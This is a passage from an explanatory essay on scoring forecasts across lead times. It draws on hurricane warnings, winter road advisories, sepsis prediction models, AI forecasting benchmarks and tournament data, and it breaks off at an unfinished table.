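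The argument becomes less clear when irreversible damage takes time to set in. If the authority can wait one more period and still prevent the damage, information that arrives in that period keeps its value, and Fisher and Hanemann show that the prospect of learning can then favour either acting or waiting. The balance also shifts if one of the choices produces useful information. Some decisions are irreversible whichever option is chosen. The OECD points out that cutting emissions commits money that can't be recovered, while delay allows warming that can't be reversed. When accuracy matters most therefore depends not only on whether a decision is irreversible, but also on which option closes off the others, and when.

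There is little evidence on how large these effects are in practice. According to the OECD, a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues found that the value of keeping options open justified more conservation, but had a considerably smaller effect than more ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation people wanted for giving up a year's chance to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

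### How much weight each date deserves

A score meant to reflect someone's decision should weight each date by how much an error on that date would cost. The organiser can cancel for 12 today or 20 tomorrow. If today's forecast is wrongly above 0.276, she cancels, which costs her 4.5 more on average than waiting. An error tomorrow would cost her more, an extra 30 if she goes ahead when the true chance of bad weather is 0.5 and an extra 16.7 if she cancels when it is 0.033, so most of the weight belongs on tomorrow's forecast. If cancelling tomorrow cost 40 instead, she should cancel today, and tomorrow's forecast would deserve no weight.

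The same reasoning applies to the earlier 100-day example, where the event happened and Forecaster A moved from 0.4 to 0.9 on day 21. Suppose the event costs an unprepared reader 100 and a precaution costs 50 on day 15. A reader who relies on A doesn't take it, because at 0.4 her expected loss is only 40. If she has no later chance, she loses 100, which is 50 more than the precaution would have cost. If she can still take it on day 21 for 60, she does, and A's slowness costs her only 10. A score that ignored every day after day 15 would be right in the first case but would penalize A too heavily in the second.

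Often nobody knows exactly when a choice will close. Scorers can then multiply the weight on each date by the chance that the choice is still open. If there is a 10% chance each day that it closes, a forecast made ten days from now should count for about 35% as much as one made today, assuming that an error would do the same harm on either day. A time-averaged score would count the two forecasts equally.

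For people who adjust repeatedly, Millner and Heyen's model implies how much weight to give forecast errors at each lead time. In each period, the decision maker has a forecast for every future period, and errors in those forecasts make her choose the wrong level. The loss from a squared error is multiplied by (*aβ*)², which is less than 1, for each further period ahead. The table gives each lead time's share of the total weight, with 5% discounting per period.

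| Cost of changing course (*α*) | 1 period ahead | 2 periods | 3 periods | 4 periods | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 12% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 70% | 21% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% | 6% |

These weights favour the nearest period even at *α* = 10, although a small improvement was most valuable four periods ahead. This is because information gained early usually stays in the forecast. Someone who learns something four periods ahead will also forecast better at three, two and one, and her score will improve each time. A score can therefore put most of its weight on late forecasts and still reward early discoveries, as long as the late forecasts use them. But it can't detect a forecaster who only catches up at the end, and that delay matters when adjustment is costly.

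Fixed weights work less well for decisions like the organiser's, because the forecasts determine when she acts. An evaluator can instead apply one decision rule to each forecaster's past forecasts and compare the average costs, much as Jewson and colleagues compared strategies on simulated data. The time of action then depends on each sequence of forecasts, and errors count only if they change what is done or when. The evaluator must know the cost of acting on each date and have enough past forecasts to estimate how they change over time. If the rule is based on a wrong estimate of how much later forecasts will improve, it may lead to acting too soon or too late, and the forecaster's score will suffer for the rule's error.

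## What was found where warnings were judged at the time people had to act?

Judging forecasts by the decisions they lead to requires a long record of similar cases and a good idea of when people had to act. Both are available for hurricanes, winter roads and hospital infections.

### Hurricanes and the value of six hours

The US Marine Forces Reserve in New Orleans schedules its hurricane preparations by the number of hours before 39-mph winds arrive. Regnier and MacKenzie (2017), in *The Hurricane Decision Simulator*, list two steps at 96 hours: sending staff ahead to an alternate headquarters and sending liaison officers to local governments. Regnier and Harr, in *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, describe a trade-off between lead time and accuracy for anyone considering a costly preparation.

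Every six hours during a storm, the National Hurricane Center calculates the probability of winds above several speeds, including 39 mph, across the region. *Efficient probability sequences* (Regnier, 2014) gives the Center's forecasts for New York City as Hurricane Sandy approached in 2012. The forecasts cover the 24 hours from 8 am on 29 October, when winds did exceed 39 mph.

| Issued at 11 am on | Hours before the period began | Probability |
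|---|---|---|
| 25 October | 93 | 0.14 |
| 26 October | 69 | 0.31 |
| 27 October | 45 | 0.42 |
| 28 October | 21 | 0.80 |
| 29 October | Already begun | 0.92 |

The average Brier score of these five forecasts is 0.32. But someone who needed almost three days to prepare had to rely on the forecast of 0.31, which scores 0.48. The average also includes a forecast issued three hours after the period began.

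One storm provides little evidence about how good a forecasting system is. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, used the centre's forecasts from the 2014–2018 seasons to estimate the false alarms, missed storms and expected annual cost for people with different decision deadlines. Evacuation decisions typically come 48 to 72 hours ahead. In that range, each six-hour cut in the lead time decision makers need can reduce the false-alarm rate by more than 10% in some regions. If each cut reduced the rate by 10%, going from 72 hours to 48 would lower it by about a third (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%).

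This gain requires no improvement in forecasting. A city that learns to evacuate in 60 hours instead of 66 can use a later forecast that the centre already issues. To decide whether faster preparation is worth its cost, the city needs to know how forecasts at those two lead times differ, which an average over all lead times doesn't show.

### Testing how forecasts change

People who can wait for the next forecast also need to know how it is likely to differ from the current one. Regnier (2014) sets a minimum standard, which she calls efficiency, that nobody should be able to improve on the latest forecast by using only the earlier ones in the series.

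- Forecasts are calibrated on every date, whatever came before. When the latest forecast is 0.3, the event happens 30% of the time, whether the previous forecast was 0.1 or 0.6.
- The next forecast equals the current one on average, so nobody can predict the direction of a revision. If rises tend to follow rises, the forecaster is absorbing news too slowly. If falls tend to follow rises, the forecasts contain noise.
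- The expected score improves with each revision, under any strictly proper scoring rule.

Regnier quotes the economist William Nordhaus, who wrote that efficient forecasts "appear jagged because they incorporate all news quickly". Sandy's steady climb from 0.14 to 0.92 isn't enough to show that its forecasts were inefficient, because forecasts of events that do happen must rise on average. A fair test has to include the storms that missed.

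Regnier then constructs two forecasting systems that score the same on each individual date, whatever scoring rule is used. Each gives a first forecast of 0.4 or 0.6 and a second of 0.2 or 0.8.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of first forecast | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Brier score of second forecast | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Average second forecast after a first of 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| How often the event happens after a fall from 0.6 to 0.2 | 20% | 33% |

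Both systems are calibrated on both dates, and each uses every probability as often as the other does, so they tie under every scoring rule on each date. They also tie under any weighted sum of those scores, including a time average, a spot score and a score that weights dates by their importance for decisions.

Someone who acts only on the second forecast would do equally well with either system. But System 2's second forecast doesn't use all the information in its first, and combining the two would improve the second Brier score to 0.149. The systems also differ for someone deciding whether to wait for the second forecast. After a first forecast of 0.6, the second is 0.8 two thirds of the time in System 1 but 40% in System 2.

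Regnier developed these ideas into tests in *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times* (2018). She applied them to the National Hurricane Center's wind probabilities and to statistical election forecasts, and found evidence that both could be improved using the predictors they already had. Her earlier paper points out that a system that is inefficient in this way can still be more useful to a decision maker than an efficient one, for example if it draws on much better information.

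### Earlier warnings on winter roads

A less accurate warning may do more good if it gives people longer to respond. *Does Getting Forecasts Earlier Matter?* (Anand, 2025) found that US National Weather Service winter weather advisories with longer lead times reduced road crashes, even when they were less accurate. The benefit of an extra hour did not shrink as lead times grew. An earlier working paper, *The Value of Forecast Improvements* (Anand, 2023), reports the design and effect sizes.

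The data cover 1.9 million county-days from 734 counties in 11 northern states between 2008 and 2018. An advisory was in force on 92,537 of those county-days. Lead time is the time from when an office issues an advisory to the predicted start of the bad weather. For example, an advisory issued at 2:53 pm on 4 February 2019 for weather expected from 6 pm the next day had a lead time of about 27 hours.

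The storms that forecasters announce furthest ahead tend to be more severe, so a simple comparison of early and late advisories would be misleading. Anand therefore compared days within the same county, month and year, and adjusted for the actual weather on that day and the days either side, the error in the snow forecast, the type of storm, the day of the week and the time of day when the advisory went out.

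Anand argues that the remaining differences in lead time come from how storms develop and from the judgment of the forecasters on shift, neither of which should otherwise affect crashes. If forecasters warn earlier when they expect unusually dangerous roads, the study would understate the benefit of early warning.

| | Crashes per 100,000 people that day |
|---|---|
| Average on days with an advisory | 11.1 |
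| Effect of one more hour of lead time | 0.03 to 0.05 fewer |
| Effect of 17.6 more hours (one standard deviation) | 0.56 to 0.83 fewer |
| Effect of more than 48 hours' lead time, compared with none | Up to 2.96 fewer |
| Effect of an error of nearly 2 inches in the snow forecast | A change of less than 0.5 |

Increasing the lead time by one standard deviation prevented about 5% to 8% of crashes on the day the advisory took effect. Some crashes happened on another day instead. When the lead time was more than about 30 hours, crashes rose on the day before, probably because people made trips such as shopping earlier.

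Anand estimates that the lead times prevented about 10 crashes per 100,000 people a year, compared with advisories issued only as the weather began, and saved around $150 million a year across the 11 states. The savings estimate doesn't subtract the cost of cancelled trips or extra road treatment.

Both the public and road crews responded to earlier warnings. In mobile phone data from 2018, each extra hour of lead time reduced visits to places such as shops and workplaces by 0.19% on the day of the advisory. In Iowa, each extra hour led snowplough crews to spread about 2% more salt and other de-icing material the day before. Anand could not determine how much each response contributed to the fall in crashes.

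The study supports the claim that an earlier, less accurate warning can do more good than a later, better one, but it doesn't compare an early and a late forecast of the same storm. It measures accuracy by the error in the snow forecast for the next 24 hours, not in the forecast available when the advisory was issued. Those 24-hour errors were larger for storms with advisories issued further ahead. People who received an early advisory could also check newer forecasts as the storm approached, so the result gives no reason to neglect the accuracy of later forecasts.

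Extra warning time does not always help. Anand cites a 2008 study by Simmons and Sutter, which found that longer lead times on tornado warnings did not reduce injuries or deaths. One possible reason is that people need only a few minutes to take shelter, while crews need hours to treat a county's roads.

### Sepsis alerts that came after the doctors acted

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, to warn staff which patients are at risk. The first version recalculated each patient's risk score, from 0 to 100, every 20 minutes.

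Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested that version on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of them. For each stay, the researchers took the highest score before each of three cutoffs. The earliest cutoff was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

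The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The other columns use the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
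| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that clinicians suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model appeared to perform well when evaluated over the whole hospital stay because many of its high scores came when patients already had sepsis. Counting only the scores given before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis still included some that came too late, because in 85% of sepsis cases clinicians had already placed one of these orders by then. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat a patient could raise the patient's score.

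Kamran and colleagues used the highest score in each stay, but a time average would have the same problem. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours and stayed for a median of 268 hours. For a patient with those times, about 98% of a time-averaged score would come from predictions made after sepsis had begun.

Reliance on doctors' orders doesn't explain the whole decline. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that did not use those orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before the first order. Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of Epic's drop may therefore reflect the difficulty of predicting earlier with less data. Using each stay's highest score could also have lowered the sepsis patients' results relative to other patients', since an early order left fewer scores to choose from. This might help explain why Epic's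 AUROC fell below 0.5.

### The newer sepsis model

These results no longer describe Epic's current model. In 2022, the company released a second version that hospitals can train on their own patients' records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using it, although more than 100 still had the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians first appeared to suspect it. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the health system.

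The new model therefore seems able to identify many patients while an alert could still help. However, clinicians in this study saw its alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available. The model's scores are unreliable without one, so clinicians had no usable forecast for these patients when they needed to act.

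*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) analysed 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern US. Staff could not see the model's predictions during testing. Under the sepsis definition used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89, and it didn't fall when the researchers excluded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics.

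That check is weaker than it sounds because this definition sets the onset of sepsis at the time of the first culture or antibiotics, so the main analysis had already removed most of the predictions in question. Excluding predictions made after the first lactate test was a stricter check, and it reduced the AUROC to 0.75, which is still well above chance.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, showed how much a model's measured performance can depend on which predictions are scored. They studied 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, again without showing clinicians the scores. The usual method took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score over the whole stay for everyone else. It gave an AUROC of 0.86.

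Clinicians cannot choose predictions this way, because they don't know in advance when sepsis will begin. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also tested the scores at each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission. They took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, and false alerts rose from 6 to 24 for every true one. Many hospitals mute alerts for a period after each one. With eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts muted later ones that would have been correct.

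Other forward-looking tests have had better results. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 over the next eight hours, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 over the next twelve. Both studies used versions trained on local patients, while Tufts used the general version. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each hour and then averaged it, so the model could not score better by assigning higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is more common.

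False alarms remain a problem even in the more favourable studies. In Wong and colleagues' study, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis at the threshold that caught 60% of cases. Neither that study nor Dutta and colleagues' measured whether the new model improved patients' health.

### From recurring events to one-off questions

Storms and hospital stays are numerous enough to measure accuracy at a particular lead time, but the samples contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. For example, the advisory from February 2019 covered 20 counties, whose crashes that day all depended on the same storm. Anand's margins of error account for this by grouping counties that share a forecast office and date.

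A question about whether a particular government will fall this year has no set of near-identical cases. An evaluator can combine it with other political questions, but must then assume that skill on one carries over to the others. Few forecasters have answered the hundreds of questions needed to detect a small difference in early accuracy.

Some lessons also apply to events that happen only once. A prediction made after someone has acted can't have informed that action, whether it concerns sepsis or a war. Tuttle and colleagues' method of looking forward from a fixed time also suits one-off questions. The effect sizes carry over much less well to other fields. An extra hour's notice helps a road crew because of how long salting takes, so that figure doesn't apply to diplomacy.

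Regnier's tests of revisions could be especially useful for questions with distant deadlines, because some of the tests don't require knowing the outcomes. An evaluator could check across many open questions whether one rise in a forecaster's probability tends to predict another. But a forecaster who never changed her forecasts would show no such pattern, so the tests can't replace a check on accuracy.

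The sepsis studies also illustrate how quickly a model's track record can go out of date. At the University of Michigan, the AUROC before clinicians suspected sepsis was 0.47 for the first version of the model and 0.80 for the second, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. Similarly, a developer may replace an AI forecaster before enough questions have resolved to judge it at the lead time a user needs.

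## What is the case for scoring the whole forecast period?

Hospitals and coastal cities know roughly when they have to act, but the readers of a public forecast rarely share a deadline. A forecast of whether a ceasefire will last may matter to an aid agency this week and to an insurer in three months. A tournament organiser usually doesn't know who the readers are or when they will decide. If she scores only the day 15 forecasts and most readers act on day 60, she is scoring forecasts that few people used. A time average covers every date, and in the cost-loss model it is the right score for someone who thinks the decision is equally likely to fall on any date.

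Scoring every day also gives forecasters a reason to keep working. If only day 15 counts, they can abandon the question on day 16 without hurting their score, leaving later readers with a stale forecast. Metaculus gives this as its reason for averaging scores. It says that scoring one-off predictions works well when everyone forecasts at the same moment, but that it wants to offer accurate forecasts at all times. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) had already praised averaging for rewarding early predictions, while acknowledging that a last-minute prediction now had very little impact.

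Metaculus acknowledges that averaging over the whole period can also give someone with excellent judgment a poor score because she had no time to update. To address this, it has considered ranking people by the forecast they have standing 10% of the way through a question's life. This would be a spot score, taken on day 10 of a 100-day question.

### What a fresh forecast can't show

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents revise their forecasts, which one forecast per question can't show. The researchers replayed the news from January to March 2026 to the agents one day at a time, and the agents could revise their forecasts on 330 questions whenever they liked. In early runs, models from DeepSeek and Qwen submitted forecasts on the first day and then advanced the calendar without revising them, so the researchers added prompts that encouraged them to update.

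The best agent, GPT-5.5, did update its forecasts, but it didn't use the news as well as it could have. Its final forecasts, which it could revise until the day before each question resolved, had the right top answer 24.8% of the time. When Goel and colleagues asked it each question afresh on that day, its top answer was right 31.2% of the time. A benchmark of fresh forecasts would therefore overstate the accuracy a user would get by relying on the agent's running forecast.

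However, the gap depends on the measure. The two methods did not differ significantly on a version of the Brier score, which also takes the probabilities into account. The evidence of poor revision is clearer in another experiment, in which every agent started from the weakest agent's forecasts. By the end, none had recovered enough to beat a forecaster who gave no answers, even though feedback on resolved questions showed them that their scores were negative.

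### How many questions does it take?

Advocates of averaging also object that one snapshot per question is a noisy measure of skill. Suppose that every event on a list has a true probability of 0.7. One forecaster always says 0.7 and her rival always says 0.6. On each question, the rival's Brier score minus hers is

0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 if the event happens, and

0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13 if it doesn't

Her average lead is therefore 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01. But her lead differs by 0.20 between the two possible outcomes, so its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.20² = 0.0084 and its standard deviation is 0.092. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives the general formula for this variance, 4*p*(1 − *p*)(*q*′ − *q*)², where *p* is the true probability and *q* and *q*′ are the two forecasts.

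Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.092/√*n*. The expected lead of 0.01 equals two standard errors when

*n* = 4 × 0.0084 / 0.01² = 336

so it takes about 340 questions. Even then, the observed lead would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, we would need about 660.

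The rival has the better score whenever fewer than 65% of the events happen. With 100 questions, that occurs about 12% of the time.

The number of questions rises steeply as the rival improves.

| Rival's forecast when the truth is 0.7 | Average difference in Brier score | Questions needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 84 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 336 |
| 0.65 | 0.0025 | 1,344 |

This helps to explain why published rules of thumb disagree. *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, says that telling consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes about 100 questions. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions. Both can be right, because the second task involves a smaller difference in skill.

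Real contests are often much shorter. MacKay won a prediction contest in his university's mathematics department during the 2010 football World Cup, which had 64 matches. He beat the runner-up, who had been copying bookmakers' odds, by 0.002. He estimates that a lead of about 0.02 would have been convincing, and concludes that he probably got lucky. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) used a simulation based on a similar contest and found that the actual winner would have needed about 576 matches to have a 95% chance of winning, even if its forecasts had been the true probabilities.

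The noise comes from seeing each event's outcome only once. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid most of it by asking AI models about computer games and simulated epidemics, which can be replayed 1,000 times from the same starting point. The share of replays in which an event happens estimates its true probability *q*, and a forecast *f* then scores (*f* − *q*)². If *q* is 0.7, a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.01 and one of 0.7 scores 0, so one simulated question shows a difference that would take hundreds of real questions to detect. However, skill at forecasting a simulated city may not carry over to real politics. Models' scores correlated strongly with two of three existing forecasting benchmarks, but the models' general capability could explain much of the correlation.

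### A hundred days, one outcome

All 100 daily scores on a question depend on the same outcome, so they don't count as 100 independent observations. Suppose the true probability stays at 0.7 until the last day, and one forecaster says 0.7 throughout while the other says 0.6. The daily difference between their scores is then either 0.07 every day or −0.13 every day. The average difference is the same as any one day's, so we still need 336 questions to separate the two forecasts, rather than the four that would be enough if the daily scores were independent.

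Averaging does help when news arrives along the way. Suppose that the true probability starts at 0.7 and reaches 0 or 1 on day 100, with uncertainty falling at a steady rate. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and her rival always says ten points less (ignoring the limits at 0 and 100%). If *q̄* is the average true probability over the 100 days and *y* is the outcome, her lead in the time-averaged score is

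0.01 + 0.2(*y* − *q̄*)

News that moves the probability by *x* on day *s* leaves the forecasts from the previous *s* days off by *x*, so it adds *xs*/100 to *y* − *q̄*. The average of (*s*/100)² over the period is about one third. The variance of *y* − *q̄* is therefore about a third of the variance for a first-day forecast, so about a third as many questions are needed.

| Scores used for each question | Questions needed |
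|---|---|
| First day only | 336 |
| All 100 days, with no news until the end | 336 |
| All 100 days, with steady news | 112 |
| 100 independent scores, if they existed | 4 |

If news arrives steadily, the average of the 100 daily scores is about as precise as the average of three independent first-day scores. That gain comes from scoring later, when less is uncertain, rather than from scoring often. A single score on day 67 would be just as precise as the average of all 100.

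Frequent scoring helps more when a forecaster's errors change from day to day. A language model may give different answers to the same question on different runs. If it is ten points too high one day and ten too low the next, the effects of luck largely cancel over 100 days. An error that comes from misunderstanding the situation can last for months, and averaging the daily scores does little to reduce its effect.

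Careful evaluators therefore treat the question as the unit of evidence. Goel and colleagues calculate their margins of error by resampling questions instead of days. In the US intelligence tournament that produced the superforecasters, the organisers averaged the daily scores within each question before averaging across questions. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain that this kept questions that stayed open for longer from dominating the result.

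### Why the best forecaster may not win

Luck matters even more when many people compete. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments in which 300 contestants each made one forecast on each of 100 questions. Their typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. In a match between two people, the more accurate one usually won. For example, someone with a typical error of 5 points beat someone with a typical error of 10 points 77% of the time. But the tournament winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate one never won.

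Aldous explains the result with a simpler case in which each of 100 events has a true probability of 0.5. A perfect forecaster's squared errors always total 25. A forecaster who randomly says 0.4 or 0.6 for each event averages a total of 26, but with a standard deviation of about 1, so she beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. In a contest, the best contestants make nearly identical forecasts and therefore get nearly identical scores. The less accurate contestants' forecasts vary more, and among 200 of them a few will have erred in the direction of what happened.

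The paradox arises only if some contestants are almost perfect. When even the best had errors of 15 points, the more accurate contestants were more likely to win, though less reliably than you might expect. Aldous also assumed that contestants make independent errors, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

These results are a good reason to distrust a ranking based on one snapshot of 100 questions, but they only partly support daily scoring. If the 0.4-or-0.6 contestant chose again at random each day, averaging over 100 days would cut the standard deviation of her total from about 1 to 0.1, and she would almost never beat 25. If she kept her first choice on each question, averaging would change nothing. Asking more questions helps in both cases. When Metaculus first tried ranking people by their average Peer score, the leaders had answered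 fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It now adds scores of zero to records with fewer than 40 questions to bring them up to 40.

### Should late errors count for more?

Some researchers would go beyond equal weights and emphasise the end of the period. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, refine their 2020 proposal to penalise late errors more heavily because forecasting gets easier over time. For a yes-or-no question open for *T* days, their preferred time-weighted Brier score is

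Σₜ *t*(*pₜ* − *y*)² / Σₜ *t*

where *pₜ* is the forecast on day *t* and the sums run from day 1 to day *T*. (Their own version adds the errors for both answers, which doubles it.) A day without a forecast counts as a forecast of 50%. This is gentler than the 2020 version, which gave such days the worst possible score.

In the earlier 100-day example, this formula gives only 4% of the weight to the 20 days when Forecaster A did worse than B. A scores 0.025 and B scores 0.090, a wider lead for A than with equal weights, when A scored 0.080 and B scored 0.090.

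Schuler and colleagues would rank a forecaster who starts wrong and ends right above one who does the reverse, because they think the second forecaster's early success is probably luck. The sample-size formula partly supports this view. Detecting a steady ten-point error at two standard errors takes about 47 questions when the true probability is 0.97, compared with 336 when it is 0.7. Late errors are therefore easier to distinguish from bad luck, provided that forecasters still make errors that large near the end.

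The researchers first tested the score in a simulation. Each tournament had 200 forecasters and ten questions open for 90 days, and the researchers varied how quickly information arrived and how long people delayed their first forecasts. They measured how closely each score tracked the forecasters' true skill, which they knew because they had set it. On average, the scores that accounted for timing tracked skill better than the plain Brier score, which ignores the days before a person's first forecast. Linear and square-root weights gave the most consistent results across the different patterns of information.

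The simulation assumed that skilled people start earlier, make less erratic forecasts and update more often. When Schuler and colleagues removed these links, the time-weighted scores lost their advantage. They suggest that the scores had been detecting skill partly through how long people delayed. If people delay because they are busy, a late start isn't evidence about their judgment. The simulation also kept each person's skill constant throughout each question, so it couldn't test whether giving later forecasts more weight would underrate someone who is especially good early.

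### What the tournament data showed

Schuler and colleagues then applied the scoring methods to the intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015, with 414,168 scores from 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions. The plain Brier score ranked forecasters quite differently from the timing-aware scores. Its association with them, on a scale similar to a correlation, was between 0.63 and 0.69, while their associations with one another were 0.94 to 1.00.

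The last column of the next table shows how strongly each score favoured members of superforecaster teams. A more negative number means these members did better relative to other people.

| Score | Days without a forecast | Weight on each day | Link with superforecaster teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Brier | Ignored | Equal | −0.56 |
| Mean daily Brier | Group's score | Equal | −0.73 |
| Ignorance-prior Brier | Count as 50% | Equal | −0.78 |
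| Square-root time-weighted | Count as 50% | √*t* | −0.82 |
| Linear time-weighted | Count as 50% | *t* | −0.85 |

Schuler and colleagues recommend the linear version because it gave superforecasters the best scores. But about three quarters of the improvement over the plain Brier score appears in the third row, which changes only how missing days count. Adding the weight *t* made little further difference, and the scores in the third and fifth rows had an association of 0.99. These data support covering the whole period much more strongly than they support emphasising its end.

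Superforecasters are also an awkward group for testing the rule, because the tournament selected them by their Brier scores. The result shows that people who did well on one rule also did well on a related one, but it doesn't show that the time-weighted score would have selected better people. A stronger test would choose one group by each rule in the first year and compare their forecasts on new questions in the second. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the project told participants it would assess them by Brier score. Under a different rule, they might have started at different times.

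The study's most surprising result was that probability training and teamwork, which earlier research had credited with improving forecasts, had a small link with better plain Brier scores but none with the timing-aware scores. Schuler and colleagues suggest that courses and meetings take time and so delay forecasts. Differences in when people joined may instead have hidden a small gain in accuracy. Because they were checking 29 variables, the researchers also used a very strict significance test, which a small effect could easily fail. The finding gives an organiser reason to check whether training slows people down, but it doesn't show that training is useless.

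### When early forecasts decide

Schuler and colleagues anticipate the objection that people often base decisions on early forecasts. They reply that only skill can consistently produce good early forecasts, and that lucky ones will eventually be followed by unlucky ones that lead to bad decisions. They add that decision makers often revise or reverse their plans in response to later, less accurate forecasts, often with bad results.

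The argument about luck holds for a single question, but it applies to late forecasts as well as early ones. Luck averages out over hundreds of questions, and a forecaster who is still ahead on day 15 has a valuable skill, even if others overtake her by day 60. The argument about reversals matters only when a plan can still change. A city that has already evacuated can't recover the cost when a better forecast arrives.

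A score over the whole period can still be the better guide for someone with an early deadline, because it is less noisy. Suppose she must act on day 15 and has 100 past questions to compare two forecasters, with steady news as before. For the first 20 days of each question, the better forecaster gives the true probability and the other gives one ten percentage points lower. The table shows how often each score would identify the better early forecaster.

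| What happens after day 20 | Score on day 15 | Time-averaged score |
|---|---|---|
| The ten-point error continues | 88% | 97% |
| Both give the true probability | 88% | 88% |
| The early leader is now five points too low, and the other gives the true probability | 88% | 50% |

If forecasters' relative skill lasts throughout the period, the later days add useful evidence about the early ones, and the score that best measures skill is also the best guide for the decision. This may well be true of a choice between superforecasters and the public, whose error curves didn't cross. In the last row, the two forecasters are equally skilled on average over the whole period, but one is more useful on day 15. Even with 1,000 questions, the time-averaged score would do no better than a coin toss at identifying the better early forecaster, while the day-15 score would almost always get it right.

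## When does weighting by decisions distort what forecasters report?

An organiser can put all of a score's weight on day 15 without giving forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. Forecasters can gain from misreporting when the weight depends on something nobody knows yet, such as whether the event will happen.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *q*. Her forecast will carry an average weight of *w*₁ if the event happens and *w*₀ if it doesn't. If she states *p*, her expected weighted Brier score is

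*qw*₁(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*w*₀*p*²

which is lowest when

*p* = *qw*₁ / (*qw*₁ + (1 − *q*)*w*₀)

If the weights are equal, they cancel out and the forecaster's best report is *q*. If *w*₁ is larger, she should report a probability above *q*. The same is true for log scores.

Weighting by decisions can make *w*₁ larger. Suppose that at the end of the year an organiser triples the weight of every question that "turned out to matter", and those are the questions where the event happened. A forecaster who expects this and believes an event has a 10% chance should report 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%.

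### Weights fixed in advance

Weights set beforehand keep a score proper because each date is in effect a separate question. The weights can differ by any amount, and they can depend on news as long as forecasters have the same news when they forecast. For example, an organiser could announce on Monday that Friday's forecasts will count ten times as much because a minister will decide that day.

It is easy to break this rule by accident when a question can end early. Metaculus gives the example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the end. If the site averaged scores only over the days before resolution, an early Yes would give the first few forecasts a very large weight. Forecasters could exploit this by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore averages over the whole scheduled period and scores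 every day after an early resolution as zero, which it calls score truncation.

Sempere and Lawsen proved in 2021 that the rule then used by GJ Open, Good Judgment's public site, lacked this protection. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question resolves No after a year. The forecaster gives some probability for the first two weeks and zero after that. Her first forecast makes up the whole average if the event happens, but counts for only 2 weeks out of 52 if it doesn't. With *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₀ = 2/52, her best first forecast is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%.

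| Forecast for the first two weeks | Expected Brier score, averaged until resolution | Expected Brier score, averaged over the scheduled year |
|---|---|---|
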